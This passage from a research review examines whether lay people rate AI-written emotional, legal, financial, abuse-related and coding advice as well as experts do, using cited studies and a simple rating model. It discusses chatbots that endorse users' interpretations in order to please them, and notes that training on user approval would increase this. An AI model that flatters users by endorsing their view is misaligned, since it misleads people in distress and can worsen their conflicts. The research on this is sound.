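| Does it express warmth or compassion? | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Does it explore the person's experiences and feelings? | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| Does it offer practical advice or help? | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.34 |
| Would it make the person feel understood? | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.20 |
| Does it dismiss the person's emotions? | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.12 |
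| **Median of all 21 questions** | **0.58** | **0.60** | **0.33** |

The paper's results section gives the crowd's median as 0.33, which matches the 21 separate values, but its discussion gives 0.20. By either figure, the crowd agreed with the experts much less than the LLM did.

The LLM's prompt, however, contained several pages of guidance on empathic listening and three conversations with the experts' scores, while the crowdworkers had no expert scores to learn from. This makes the comparison between the LLM and the crowd less fair than the one between the crowd and the experts, who had only a brief overview of the questions and no shared training.

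Lack of expertise can't fully explain the crowd's low agreement with the experts. Recognising practical advice takes no training in communication, yet the crowd's kappa with the experts on whether a reply offered it was only 0.34. Some crowdworkers may have read quickly, or used the seven-point scale differently from one another. Kumar and colleagues say the crowd and the experts may have put in different amounts of effort, which they could not separate from a difference in skill.

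The crowd agreed most with the experts on the three questions from a collection called EPITOME, with kappas of 0.70, 0.51 and 0.37. EPITOME's crowdworkers had up to an hour of training, with feedback on 100 practice ratings. Kumar and colleagues conclude that training does not close the gap, noting that these workers still fell well short of the experts on whether a reply explores the person's feelings. But on the other two questions, about warmth and communicating understanding, the workers agreed with the experts' median at least as well as a typical pair of experts agreed with each other.

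The result is evidence that lay people can learn to recognise these behaviours, but it doesn't show that the trained crowdworkers are as good as experts. The median of three experts' scores varies less than a single expert's score, and EPITOME's three-point scale leaves less room for raters to differ.

Dismissiveness seems much harder to spot. In one conversation, a supporter wrote, "Yea, we all wish things were different". The experts called this dismissive because it treats the person's trouble as something everyone goes through. Only one of four crowdworkers agreed. The others took the remark as validating the person's emotions, as encouraging them to say more and as demonstrating understanding.

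In 48% of the conversations that the experts called dismissive, at least one crowdworker thought the reply validated the person or showed understanding. No two experts disagreed in this way. The comparison is a little unfair to the crowd, because some conversations had as many as eleven crowdworkers, and so more chances for one to differ. The LLM agreed closely with experts on most questions, but it was hardly better than the crowd at detecting dismissiveness (kappa of 0.17), which may matter most to someone in distress.

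The crowd also gave higher average scores than the experts on 18 of the 21 questions. Kumar and colleagues call this "empathy inflation" and suggest that lay raters give people credit for meaning well. For example, someone who writes "we all wish things were different" is probably trying to help. A lay rater may score that intention, whereas an expert who scores only the effect of the words will mark the reply down.

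### When support endorses the user's view

A reply can be warm and still do something a therapist would avoid, such as telling the woman in the earlier example that her sister doesn't care about her. Chi and colleagues designed their study of AI emotional support around this problem. They worked with a clinical psychologist to list nine behaviours, then used a statistical analysis of 8,930 AI replies to sort these into three groups.

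*Soothe* covers comforting the user, such as by naming their feelings, calming them down or affirming their worth. *Reframe* covers trying to change how the user sees the situation, such as by offering another explanation or gently disputing who was to blame. *Endorse* covers agreeing with the user's account of why something happened or who was in the wrong, or intensifying the user's emotions. "So from where you're standing, it felt deliberate" reports the user's view without endorsing it, while "They clearly don't respect you" endorses it by treating a guess about someone's motives as fact.

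GPT-5.6 Luna answered 2,991 Reddit posts by people who were venting or asking for advice. It answered each post three times, as a close friend, as a licensed therapist and with no assigned role. Two other LLMs scored the replies. Both roles made the replies more soothing. Compared with replies written without a role, those written as a friend endorsed more and reframed less, while those written as a therapist endorsed less and reframed more. The friend replies agreed with the user's interpretation of events 13 percentage points more often than the therapist replies.

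To test whether people notice this, Chi and colleagues recruited 94 adults in the United States. Each read one post and its three replies. They did not know about the roles or that an AI had written the replies. They marked which of the nine behaviours each reply contained, using a simplified version of the researchers' list, and rated how helpful and desirable the reply was. About three people rated each reply. Two raters from a university counselling programme independently coded 60 of the replies. Both groups used similar lists, so the comparison is fair.

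| Group of behaviours | Kappa between the two experts | Kappa between lay average and expert average | Lay majority's sensitivity | Lay majority's specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soothe | 0.80 | 0.53 | 86% | 59% |
| Reframe | 0.69 | 0.51 | 67% | 80% |
| Endorse | 0.40 | 0.41 | 60% | 86% |

The paper's main claim is that lay readers tend to miss endorsement. Both experts marked a form of endorsement as present in 30 cases, and the lay majority found 18 of them (60%). With so few cases, the true detection rate could plausibly be between 42% and 75%. If any reply contained more than one form of endorsement, the 30 cases come from fewer than 30 replies, and the uncertainty is greater.

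The lay raters missed more cases of endorsement than of soothing, but raised fewer false alarms about it. Adding sensitivity and specificity and subtracting 100 takes both kinds of error into account, so that guessing scores 0 and perfect detection scores 100. The lay majority scores 45 for soothing, 47 for reframing and 46 for endorsing. By this measure, lay people were no worse at distinguishing replies with endorsement from replies without it than they were with the other two, but they were more reluctant to say it was there. The figure for soothing is the least certain, because most AI replies soothe and there were probably few without it to test specificity on.

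The experts did not find endorsement easy to judge either. Their kappa of 0.40 has a confidence interval from 0.04 to 0.64, so their true agreement could be anything from almost none to fairly good. The 30 cases are only those on which both experts agreed, so by definition neither expert missed any. No third expert was included to show how many an independent professional would have found, so a detection rate of 60% might be well below a professional's or quite close to it.

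The lay average agreed with the expert average on endorsement about as well as the two experts agreed with each other. This comparison favours the lay raters, because averaging removes some of the noise in individual scores. Individual lay raters agreed very little with one another on endorsement (ICC 0.08, compared with 0.29 for soothing and 0.27 for reframing), so any useful signal comes from pooling several raters' scores.

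The two LLM judges' results are better evidence of a real gap between lay raters and experts. On endorsement, the LLMs' kappas with the expert average were 0.63 and 0.65, well above the lay raters' 0.41, so the experts' codes must contain a good deal of consistent information that the lay raters missed. But the lay raters also trailed both LLMs on soothing and reframing, though by slightly less. The results fit a general difference between lay and expert coding at least as well as a particular failure by lay raters to recognise endorsement.

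### Equally helpful replies

Chi and colleagues also argue that lay people's overall ratings hide the difference between the roles. On a scale from 0 to 4, the friend's replies averaged 2.87 for helpfulness, the therapist's 2.78 and those with no role 2.73. The researchers had said in advance that they would treat the friend and the therapist as equally helpful if the gap was under 0.5 points. The estimated gap was 0.10 points in the friend's favour, with a 90% interval from −0.08 to 0.27, so the two counted as equally helpful. They would also have done so with a limit of 0.3.

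However, a different test result was very unlikely. The friend endorsed the user's interpretation in about 13 more replies out of every 100 than the therapist did. Even if lay raters had taken a full point off each of those extra replies, the friend's average would have fallen by only 0.13 points. The gap may have been wider in the lay study, whose 30 posts the researchers had chosen to include both strong and weak endorsement, but any likely effect on the average would still be small compared with the limit of 0.5 points. A better test would compare the helpfulness scores of individual replies that endorsed the user's view with those of replies that did not.

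Desirability ratings were less even. The friend's replies averaged 2.93 and the therapist's 2.67, a gap that passed the equivalence test with a margin of 0.5 points but failed it with a margin of 0.4. The differences among the three roles were not statistically significant (*p* = 0.085), but a modest preference for the friend remains possible. If users do prefer replies that take their side, training a chatbot on their approval would make it endorse them more.

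Lay raters identified which role a reply came from 48% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from guessing, mainly because they recognised the therapist's replies. So some of them noticed a difference in style and still found the replies about equally helpful. This isn't necessarily a mistake, since a rater can see that a reply takes the user's side and think that a friend should do so.

Whether it is a mistake depends on whether endorsement does harm, which the study did not measure. Chi and colleagues give a plausible reason for concern from research on co-rumination, in which friends discuss a problem so often that they feel worse. They also say that endorsement can be appropriate, for instance when someone really has been treated unfairly. The experts coded whether a reply endorsed the user's view, not whether the reply was bad, so the study tests whether lay people can detect endorsement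 rather than whether they can tell better support from worse.

The lay raters were also reading about strangers' problems, and the people who wrote the Reddit posts never saw the replies. Someone in distress might find endorsement more appealing than an onlooker does, or might reject it because they know more about the people involved than the chatbot was told. Each reply was also only the first in what might have become a long conversation.

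### What the recipient felt

Only one of these studies, by Kumar and colleagues, has ratings from the people who received the support. In one of the four collections it used, people recorded a message about a difficult personal situation, read a written reply and rated how it had made them feel. Crowdworkers and experts read the same exchanges and rated how much each reply would make the person feel understood, validated, affirmed, accepted, cared for and seen. The recipients' own ratings are available only for these six of the collection's nine questions.

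On these questions, the recipient's rating is the natural standard because the onlookers are trying to predict it. The crowd predicted it better than the experts did, with a median kappa of 0.33 compared with 0.11. Yet the experts agreed fairly well with one another on the same six questions, with typical kappas between 0.55 and 0.65. They shared an idea of what makes a reply empathetic, but it predicted recipients' scores poorly.

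One explanation is that ordinary people know better than communication scholars what it is like to get such a reply. Another is that the recipients and the crowd both scored generously. Recipients mostly used 5, 6 and 7 on the seven-point scale, while the experts scored lower, and weighted kappa counts a difference in strictness as disagreement. If a generous rater gave three replies 5, 6 and 7 and an expert gave them 2, 3 and 4, they would rank the replies in the same order, but their weighted kappa would be only 0.13, close to what the experts actually got.

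So the experts may have recognised which replies made people feel more understood, but scored all the replies lower. Correlating each group's scores with the recipients' scores would help settle this, because a correlation is not affected by how strictly each group scores overall.

The recipients' scores may be too high. Kumar and colleagues suggest that people want to seem gracious towards a stranger who has tried to help, and that crowdworkers feel some of the same pressure. That would make the two groups' opinions look more alike than they are.

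Even an honest rating from the person who received the reply reflects only how it felt at the time. For example, a woman whose sister missed her birthday dinner may feel understood when a chatbot tells her that her sister didn't care. If the sister was actually ill, the reply may also start a quarrel, which neither the woman's rating nor an onlooker's would reflect.

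## Does the gap appear outside health?

People also ask chatbots whether a landlord can evict them, which shares to buy, how to find spyware on a phone and why a program crashes. Some of these answers are easier to check than medical advice. For example, a programmer can run the suggested code to see whether the program still crashes. If lay people miss faults in medical answers mainly because they can't check them, their ratings should be more reliable in fields where they can.

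The studies of law, finance, security and software below are less complete than the best ones in medicine. None combines lay raters, a reference judgement and the same questions for experts and lay people, so none directly measures how much worse lay raters are than experts at telling good answers from bad. They do give some idea of which faults lay readers notice or miss.

### Legal advice that nobody checked

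Lay people in Britain were more willing to act on a chatbot's legal advice than on a lawyer's when they did not know which was which. Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues (2024), in *Objection Overruled!*, found this in two experiments and used a third to test whether people could identify the source, with 288 participants in all. They prepared 18 questions about traffic, planning and property law, inspired by posts on a Reddit forum for British legal problems. GPT-4o and a lawyer from the relevant field each answered every question. In the first two experiments, each participant read nine answers by GPT-4o and nine by lawyers, and rated from 1 to 9 how far they agreed that they would feel confident acting on the advice.

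| Experiment | GPT-4o's advice | Lawyers' advice | *p* value |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, source hidden (50 people) | 7.23 | 6.74 | < 0.001 |
| First, source shown (50 people) | 7.42 | 7.30 | 0.28 |
| Second, source hidden (78 people) | 7.08 | 6.82 | 0.002 |

The preference for GPT-4o was small, but it appeared again in the second experiment. It shrank when people saw the source, mainly because they rated the lawyers' advice about half a point higher than people who didn't see the source. A direct test of whether the labels changed the gap gave *p* = 0.04, so this effect is less certain than the preference.

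Preferring GPT-4o's advice would be a mistake only if the lawyers' advice was better, and Schneiders and colleagues did not assess the accuracy of either. They also had no experts rate the answers, so the study cannot show a gap between expert and lay judgements.

The lawyers may have been right, since one of the published examples suggests a problem with GPT-4o's advice. Someone asked about a ticket for breaking "Section 5(1)(a) of the Road Traffic Offenses law". GPT-4o repeated this name and explained that the section is about obstructing the road. The lawyer assumed that the ticket referred to section 5 of the Road Traffic Regulation Act 1984, which makes it an offence to break a traffic order for a particular road. If the lawyer was right, GPT-4o explained the wrong offence, and few lay readers would know.

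But the lawyers were not at their best either. They worked unpaid, they wrote one-paragraph summaries, which lawyers rarely give clients, and the researchers cut some of the text. A panel of other lawyers might have found faults in both sets of answers.

Low ratings are also hard to interpret when raters are asked whether they would act on the advice. In another example, a landlord had agreed in conversation to a tenant's dog but was now threatening eviction under a "no pets" clause. The lawyer suggested arguing that the conversation had changed the lease, but warned that this was "a hard argument to make". A reader who understands that warning should be less confident in relying on the argument. So the lawyers may have scored lower partly because they were frank about weak cases.

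GPT-4o's answers averaged 124 words to the lawyers' 170 and scored as harder to read on a readability formula, so neither greater length nor simpler wording explains the preference for them. Schneiders and colleagues suggest that people may have mistaken complexity for quality, but they did not test this.

Three of GPT-4o's 18 answers also had an unfair advantage because they opened with words such as "As a lawyer". The researchers removed these words for the third experiment, but not for the first two. Each participant would have seen one or two of these answers on average. The words would have had to raise the score of each of these answers by about three points to produce the whole gap in the first experiment, so they can't be the main cause.

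In the third experiment, 110 people judged whether GPT-4o or a lawyer had written each answer. Given one answer from each, they would rate the lawyer's as more likely to have come from a lawyer about 59% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. The paper's subtitle says that lay people "can Distinguish Large Language Models from Lawyers", but this result shows only that they do somewhat better than chance. Neither this experiment nor the similar one with medical answers shows whether people can tell good advice from bad.

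### The same financial advice in three styles

One study of financial advice, however, seems to be good evidence that lay people can recognise better advice. In *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice* (Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha, 2026), 285 adults in the United States rated expert advice above AI advice on nine of ten questions. The group that saw no labels still rated expert advice higher on eight.

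However, the "expert" and "AI" advice contained the same facts, figures, reasoning and recommendation. The study used three versions of the advice for each of eight situations, such as paying off a debt or buying travel insurance. The AI version was impersonal and analytical, the expert version was measured and built around principles of financial planning, and the third read like a post on an online forum. The researchers produced all three from drafting and prompting instructions, so the expert version was not a sample of what financial planners write. A chatbot could easily produce advice in that style if asked.

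The study has no expert raters, but it doesn't need a reference judgement because the recommendations differed only in wording. It shows how much wording alone can change ratings.

Some of the differences in ratings between the two versions were reasonable. Participants found the expert version easier to read, by 0.41 points on a scale from 1 to 7, and that question is about wording. But they also thought that following the expert version was less likely to put the person at financial risk, by 0.33 points, although both versions recommended the same thing. Lay readers who judge financial risk by writing style can be misled by a bad adviser who writes well.

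One of the ten questions asked whether participants would feel comfortable following the advice, which is close to what Schneiders and colleagues asked in the law study. Without labels, the expert version scored 0.33 points higher than the AI version on this question, or 5.5% of the scale's range. The preference for GPT-4o's legal advice was 3% to 6% of the range of its own scale. Differences in style alone could therefore have produced a preference as large as the one in the law study, even if the lawyers' advice and GPT-4o's had been equally good.

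People who saw the AI version falsely labelled as a planner's or forum member's advice rated its overall quality 0.40 points higher than people who saw no labels. Correct labels had a smaller effect.

### Better and worse financial advisers

*Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?* (Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues, 2025) could test whether users recognise good financial advice because it compared advice that differed in substance and had a way to tell which was better. In late 2024, people at a university who were interested in investing took the role of an investor described in a short story, such as a cautious person who wants steady dividends. They told a chatbot about their preferences, discussed four companies with it and then ranked the companies by how much they wanted to invest in each. The chatbot ran on a small version of Meta's Llama 3.1 model.

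A financial expert had already scored each company from 0 to 3 by how many of the investor's three preferences it met, and these scores gave the reference ranking. The researchers used Spearman's rho to measure how closely each participant's ranking matched the reference. Rho is 1 if two rankings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. It measures the advice only indirectly, because it also depends on how well the participant understood the story and the conversation.

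Participants in one experiment tried an adviser that had a record of their preferences and one that did not. Participants in the other tried two advisers that both had this record but had different personalities. The extroverted adviser was cheerful and open, while the conscientious one was more reserved and careful. After ranking the companies, participants rated each adviser from 1 to 7 on seven statements, two of which appear in the table.

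| Adviser | Match with the expert's ranking (rho) | Willing to use the adviser | Satisfied overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the user's preferences | 0.11 | 5.3 | 5.3 |
| With the user's preferences | 0.31 | 5.5 | 5.7 |
| Conscientious | 0.26 | 4.9 | 5.3 |
| Extroverted | 0.12 | 5.5 | 5.6 |

Takayanagi and colleagues conclude that users "appear insensitive to the quality of advice being given", or even prefer the worse adviser. The claim about preference is based on a comparison of two adviser personalities. Participants were more willing to use the extroverted adviser (*p* = 0.005), though not significantly more satisfied with it. Their rankings matched the expert's less closely after talking to it than after talking to the other adviser.

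But the paper reports no test of whether the extroverted adviser led to worse rankings, and the data are probably too limited to show it. People ranked only four companies, so chance strongly affects the results. Random rankings would typically give a rho about 0.58 above or below zero. With about 30 people per adviser, the difference between two advisers has a standard error of roughly 0.15, which is about the same as the observed difference of 0.14. Participants may have preferred the worse adviser or the more cheerful of two equally good ones.

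The evidence for insensitivity comes mainly from the other experiment, in which 29 people compared advisers that had their preferences with advisers that did not. Of the seven ratings, only the one for whether the adviser provided the financial knowledge they needed differed significantly. The researchers infer that participants could not tell whether the adviser was personalising its advice. But the difference in rankings across all 29 people (a rho of 0.31 against 0.11) was not significant either. It was significant only among people whose preferences the adviser had mostly recorded correctly, whose rho averaged 0.48.

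There were 21 of these people, judging by the published averages. All seven of their ratings were higher for the adviser that had their preferences, but none of the differences was significant at the 0.05 level.

Subtracting their scores from the totals gives the ratings of the other eight people, whose preferences the adviser had mostly got wrong. Rankings after such failures correlated negatively with the expert's (rho of −0.23), so the bad information seems to have made the advice harmful.

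| Statement | Group | Adviser without preferences | Adviser with preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The advisor understands my needs" | Preferences mostly right (21 people) | 5.76 | 5.90 |
| "The advisor understands my needs" | Preferences mostly wrong (8 people) | 5.75 | 5.25 |
| "The advisor gave me good suggestions" | Preferences mostly right (21 people) | 5.38 | 5.81 |
| "The advisor gave me good suggestions" | Preferences mostly wrong (8 people) | 4.88 | 4.75 |

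The eight people rated the personalised adviser half a point lower than the other one for understanding their needs, while the 21 rated it slightly higher. The 21 also rated its suggestions as better than the other adviser's, but the eight did not. Eight people are far too few to support a firm conclusion, and they also gave lower scores to the other adviser's suggestions. But one would expect this pattern if users could partly tell when an adviser had misunderstood them.

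Even so, the eight gave an adviser that had misunderstood them more than 5 out of 7 for understanding their needs. As with the inaccurate medical answers, people seem to have noticed some of the difference and approved of the bad advice anyway. If this pattern is real, the gap here is a partial failure to tell good advice from bad.

### Advice for people whose partners spy on them

Some people use technology to watch, harass or control a partner or former partner, for example by putting spyware on their phone. In *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse*, Prakash, Almansoori and colleagues (2026) tested how well chatbots advise survivors of this abuse. They collected real or realistic questions from earlier research, Reddit and Quora. They put these questions to two general models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and to Ruth and Aimee, two chatbot services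 for people facing violence from a partner.

Two of the researchers graded 268 answers for accuracy, completeness and safety, after finding trustworthy sources on each question. They judged 86% of the answers imperfect in at least one of these respects. The chatbots recommended a VPN, which hides a user's internet address, in 21 cases where it would not help, such as when spyware was already on the phone. In 49 cases they did not mention that some spyware can survive a factory reset. They also often failed to warn that an abuser who loses access may become more dangerous.

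The two researchers agreed well on completeness (kappa 0.75) and safety (0.73) when both graded the same 30 answers. Their agreement on accuracy is harder to assess because they rated all 30 fully accurate, so the study never tested whether they would agree on which answers were inaccurate. Yet they later marked 44% of the answers from GPT-4o, the most accurate of the four chatbots, as less than fully accurate. At that rate, 30 randomly chosen answers would almost never all be fully accurate, so either the 30 were unusual or the researchers became stricter afterwards.

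Prakash and colleagues then recruited 114 people who had experienced this kind of abuse. Each participant read five questions, each with a chatbot's answer, and rated how confident they would be in following the advice and how difficult it would be to follow. The researchers call this actionability, and they asked survivors to rate it because they believed only people with such experience can judge it.

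Survivors' ratings of actionability did not differ significantly between the answers that the researchers had graded perfect and the rest. Survivors did not rate accuracy, completeness or safety, so this result does not show that they failed to see differences in those qualities. Advice to leave a shared phone plan may be correct but very difficult to follow for someone whose partner pays the bills. A survivor could rightly rate advice to install a VPN as more actionable because it is easy to do, even where it does nothing to stop the abuse.

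The comparison was also too small to show much. It included only 22 perfect answers, which the researchers divided by chatbot: ten from GPT-4o, five each from Claude and Ruth, and two from Aimee. Three or four survivors rated each answer. Even for GPT-4o, a difference in average confidence between perfect and imperfect answers would have been significant only if it reached about a third of a point on a scale from 0 to 3. That estimate is rough and does not correct for the 28 comparisons the researchers ran. The difference between the chatbots that survivors rated highest and lowest was 0.37 points.

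Prakash and colleagues acknowledge that the small number of perfect answers may explain the result. Survivors also agreed poorly with one another (ICC below 0.4), which makes a difference harder to detect. Some of that disagreement probably reflects their circumstances more than their judgement, since a person who lives with others can find it impossible to follow advice that is easy for someone living alone.

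The ratings of whole chatbots are more informative. Survivors were most confident about following Aimee's advice, with an average confidence of 2.35 out of 3, and found it the easiest to follow. The researchers judged 74% of Aimee's answers unsafe, the highest share of the four chatbots, compared with 54% for GPT-4o. This difference in ranking is worrying because an unsafe answer that people feel confident about following can do more harm than one they ignore.

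But survivors rated Ruth lowest, and it also had the largest share of answers with inaccuracies, at 62%. They may have marked it down for reasons other than accuracy, since many found its answers overwhelming. One ran to 692 words, and every answer began with a standard preamble. With only four chatbots, the two groups' rankings could agree or disagree by chance.

Survivors' written comments show more clearly what they noticed. The fear that following the advice would provoke the abuser came up 72 times. The researchers had listed this risk among the main omissions, and the survivors raised it without seeing that list. One pointed out that getting a separate phone contract could start an argument about why she wanted it.

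Sometimes the two groups objected to the same advice for different reasons. The researchers criticised the chatbots for recommending radio-frequency detectors because the devices are largely ineffective at finding hidden trackers, while survivors complained that the detectors were expensive and complicated. The researchers thought that changing passwords would do little against online harassment, while survivors disliked the time it took and worried about forgetting the new ones. A survivor's low rating could therefore point to bad advice even if the survivor did not know it was technically wrong, but survivors' ratings would not help identify bad advice that was cheap and easy to follow.

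### Programmers who missed errors

An early study of programming gave its raters much better means of checking answers. *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?* (Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues, 2023) compared ChatGPT's answers with those on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers help one another. ChatGPT then ran on GPT-3.5, so the results are out of date as a measure of what chatbots can do. The researchers checked its answers to 517 questions against the human answers that the askers had accepted, official documentation and other sources. They found incorrect information in 52% of ChatGPT's answers.

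Twelve people then compared pairs of answers, one by ChatGPT and one by a person, without knowing which was which. The paper's abstract reports that they preferred ChatGPT's answer 35% of the time and overlooked its errors 39% of the time. Of the ChatGPT answers they preferred, 77% were wrong.

But the participants preferred the human answer 65% of the time. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated the human answers 4.41 for correctness and ChatGPT's 3.21, a much larger difference than lay people saw between accurate and inaccurate medical answers.

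The participants were eleven students and one software engineer, all with at least three years of programming experience. In this respect they resemble the junior doctors in the Hannover study more than patients. The study shows that people with some training can still miss errors, but it can't show a gap between experts and lay people because it included no lay raters.

Kabir and colleagues chose eight questions for this part of the study, and ChatGPT had answered five of them incorrectly. If correctness had made no difference to when participants preferred ChatGPT, about 63% of the ChatGPT answers they preferred would have been wrong. The observed share was 77%, but it is based on a couple of dozen choices at most, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

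Participants identified 61% of the incorrect answers. The paper does not report what share of the correct answers they identified as correct, but the large difference in correctness scores suggests that they were not doubting answers at random.

The twelve participants could search the web and run the code, but they could not look up the original Stack Overflow page or ask ChatGPT. All of them tested part of at least one answer on their own computers. Kabir and colleagues observed that participants often missed errors when checking an answer required running code in a full programming environment or reading long documentation. Seven said that ChatGPT's thorough, readable explanations had persuaded them, and six blamed their own lack of expertise. Yet the researchers found no significant link between knowing a topic and spotting the errors, though twelve people may have been too few to reveal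 one.

### What readers can check

Readers were best at judging the parts of an answer that they could compare with something they knew or could find out. The programmers could run code, the survivors knew how an abusive partner might react, and the people playing investors had read the story and could tell, to some extent, whether the adviser had understood it.

Their judgement was weaker where checking required technical knowledge. Some of the investors confused growth stocks, which are shares in companies expected to expand quickly, with value stocks, which seem cheap for what the company is worth. An adviser that made the same mistake would have sounded right to them. Likewise, a survivor who resets an infected phone has no obvious way to tell that the spyware is still there.

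As with the playdough advice, people who use code discover only some of its faults, because code can produce the right result and still contain a security hole.

The time people have to check an answer also matters. The programmers had 20 minutes and got through about five questions each, or roughly four minutes per pair of answers. In the first law experiment, the typical participant finished 18 legal cases and two attention checks in about 15 minutes, or about 45 seconds each. British legislation is free to read online, so a careful reader with more time could have looked up the traffic offence that GPT-4o described, but hardly anyone could have done so in 45 seconds.

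This explanation fits the results, but the studies differ in too many other ways to confirm it. The programmers had training as well as tools, and ChatGPT's errors in 2023 may have been unusually easy to find. A better test would keep the field and the answers the same and vary only whether people can check them. Researchers could give two groups of lay people the same legal answers, let one group look up the legislation, and compare both groups' ratings with the verdict of a panel of lawyers.

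## Why do lay readers miss what experts notice?

The parent who gives the incomplete fever advice five stars may not know about the danger to young babies. But even a parent who does know might not notice that the warning is missing. The reply may sound so confident that the parent doesn't question it, or the parent may care most about whether it is easy to follow. They may have just read a much worse reply, or only skimmed this one.

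Researchers have used each of these reasons to explain the gap between experts and lay readers, and several may apply at once. Each implies that a different change would help, so researchers can test them separately.

| Why the parent missed the omission | What should help if this is the reason |
|---|---|
| They don't know what a complete answer contains | Telling them |
| The tone, length or confidence of the reply won them over | Giving good and bad replies the same style |
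| They want something other than completeness | Asking them specifically about completeness |
| They compared it with a worse reply | Showing it beside a better one |
| They read it too quickly | More time, or a reason to take more care |

### Knowing what the answer should have said

A suspicious reader can look up a false statement, but an omission gives them nothing to look up.

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested how much lay people can tell from an answer when they know little about the subject. They showed 301 people in the United States 40 questions each that an LLM had answered. Participants read the LLM's explanation and estimated the probability that its answer was correct. Some questions were multiple-choice, in ten subjects at levels from high school to professional exams, and others were trivia. The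 researchers chose questions hard enough that the LLMs got only 50% to 63% right.

With ordinary explanations, participants gave the correct answer a higher probability than the incorrect one in about 59 or 60 out of 100 pairs, compared with 50 for guessing. The probabilities the LLMs computed for their answers were higher for the correct one in 75 to 78 pairs. So the LLMs' explanations left out information about which answers were doubtful.

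On the multiple-choice questions, participants also gave their own answers, which matched the LLM's 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the LLM was right on 39% of those questions. Steyvers and colleagues take this as a sign that participants lacked the knowledge to correct the LLM.

However, participants seem to have known something. The LLM was wrong on 61% of the questions where they overruled it, compared with about half of all questions. When they overruled a wrong answer, they chose the right one about 54% of the time (33 / 61), whereas random picks from the other three options would be right 33% of the time. But they also overruled so many correct answers that they would have scored higher by never overruling the LLM.

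People who rated their own knowledge of a subject above 50% were not significantly better at spotting the LLM's errors. This is weak evidence that knowledge doesn't help, because people who think they know a subject may not. The study included no specialists for comparison.

Ignorance also doesn't explain why lay people approve of so many bad answers, since someone who can't check an answer could distrust it instead. For *Evaluating Machine Expertise*, Chen and Leitch (2025) interviewed 14 graduate students about how they used LLMs. The students were more confident in code, which they could run, than in explanations of academic texts, which they found hard to verify. One said they "just couldn't trust" an LLM with difficult reading.

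*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023) found something similar in fact-checking. People who judged claims without help had low confidence in their verdicts. People who received retrieved evidence or an LLM's explanation were more confident, and their confidence averaged above 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1 even when they were wrong. Retrieved evidence raised confidence more than an LLM's explanation alone did, so the effect is not specific to the way LLMs write.

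Expertise may also change what people notice. In *Categorization and Representation of Physics Problems by Experts and Novices*, Chi, Feltovich and Glaser (1981) asked undergraduates and doctoral students to sort physics problems into groups. The undergraduates tended to group problems by the objects in them, such as springs or inclined planes, while the doctoral students grouped them by the principle needed to solve them, such as the conservation of energy. Sorting problems is not the same as judging answers, but a lay reader may similarly think two replies about fever are alike when a doctor sees that only one deals with the dangerous case.

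### Length, confidence and tone

Readers who can't judge an answer's content may rely on surface cues instead. The cleanest way to test this is to change a cue and keep the content the same. Kapadia and colleagues did this with financial advice and found that wording alone changed ratings. Steyvers and colleagues did the same for length and confidence in a second experiment, with 179 of their participants.

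They produced nine versions of the explanation for each answer. Each version began with a statement that the LLM was sure, somewhat sure or not sure, followed by a long explanation, a short one or nothing. Depending on the LLM, a long version typically had 64 to 115 words and a short one 24 to 34. Different people saw different versions of the same answer, so any effect on their ratings had to come from the explanation.

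Longer explanations made people more confident that the answer was right, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. They favoured the correct answer in 54% of pairs when they saw long explanations and in 57% when they saw only the statement of confidence. The data were about four times as likely if length did not affect this ability as if it did.

How confident the wording sounded also strongly affected people's judgments. Relying on it made them worse judges in the experiment, because the researchers assigned the wording without regard to whether the answer was likely to be right. But when Steyvers and colleagues kept only the ratings where the wording roughly matched the LLM's computed probability, people distinguished right from wrong answers better than they had with ordinary explanations. The researchers selected these ratings after the experiment, so the result needs a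 fresh test, but it suggests that relying on surface cues is a mistake only when they have little to do with accuracy.

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had five LLMs write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. They told the models to sound authoritative or cautious, or gave no instruction about tone. Crowdworkers marked the errors in each text, and the three researchers checked a smaller sample themselves to estimate the true error rate.

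| Tone of the text | Crowdworkers found a factual error | Researchers found a factual error |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers found the fewest errors in the assertive texts, where the researchers found the most. The texts also varied in accuracy, since the cautious ones tended to be shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong. That should have led the crowdworkers to find fewer errors in the cautious texts, but they found more.

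The researchers' column is less reliable than it looks. They checked only about 50 or 60 texts of each kind, so 12.5% represents about six texts. They also knew what they were testing and could probably recognise the tone. The crowdworkers' column doesn't have these problems and shows the same trend. Complicated language had no comparable effect. Crowdworkers found factual errors in 5.1% of the simply worded texts and 4.4% of the complex ones.

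When a text is poor in one respect, people can mark it down in others too. Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed crowdworkers a text that the LLM had written for a different request. Crowdworkers rated these texts as less factual, although being irrelevant didn't make their facts any less true. A good quality may likewise raise people's ratings of other qualities, which could be why people in the study by Shekar and colleagues approved of inaccurate medical answers that were clearly written but no longer than the accurate ones.

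These experiments show that surface cues affect lay ratings, but none tested whether specialists in the subject respond to the same cues.

### A simple model of a rating

A small model can show how surface cues and missing knowledge combine. It is only an illustration, with numbers chosen for the purpose rather than estimated from data. Suppose that

rating = *a* × surface polish + *b* × correctness + noise

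Polish and correctness are independent, and each has a variance of 1. The weight *a* is how strongly the rater responds to polish, and *b* is how strongly they respond to correctness. Noise covers everything else, such as mood or a misread sentence, and has a standard deviation of σ.

Because correctness is independent of polish and noise, its covariance with the rating is *b*. The variance of the rating is *a*² + *b*² + σ². Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations gives the correlation between the rating and correctness:

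correlation = *b* / √(*a*² + *b*² + σ²)

Suppose that a lay rater has *a* = 0.8, *b* = 0.3 and σ = 1, while an expert rater has *a* = 0.3, *b* = 0.9 and σ = 0.5. Then

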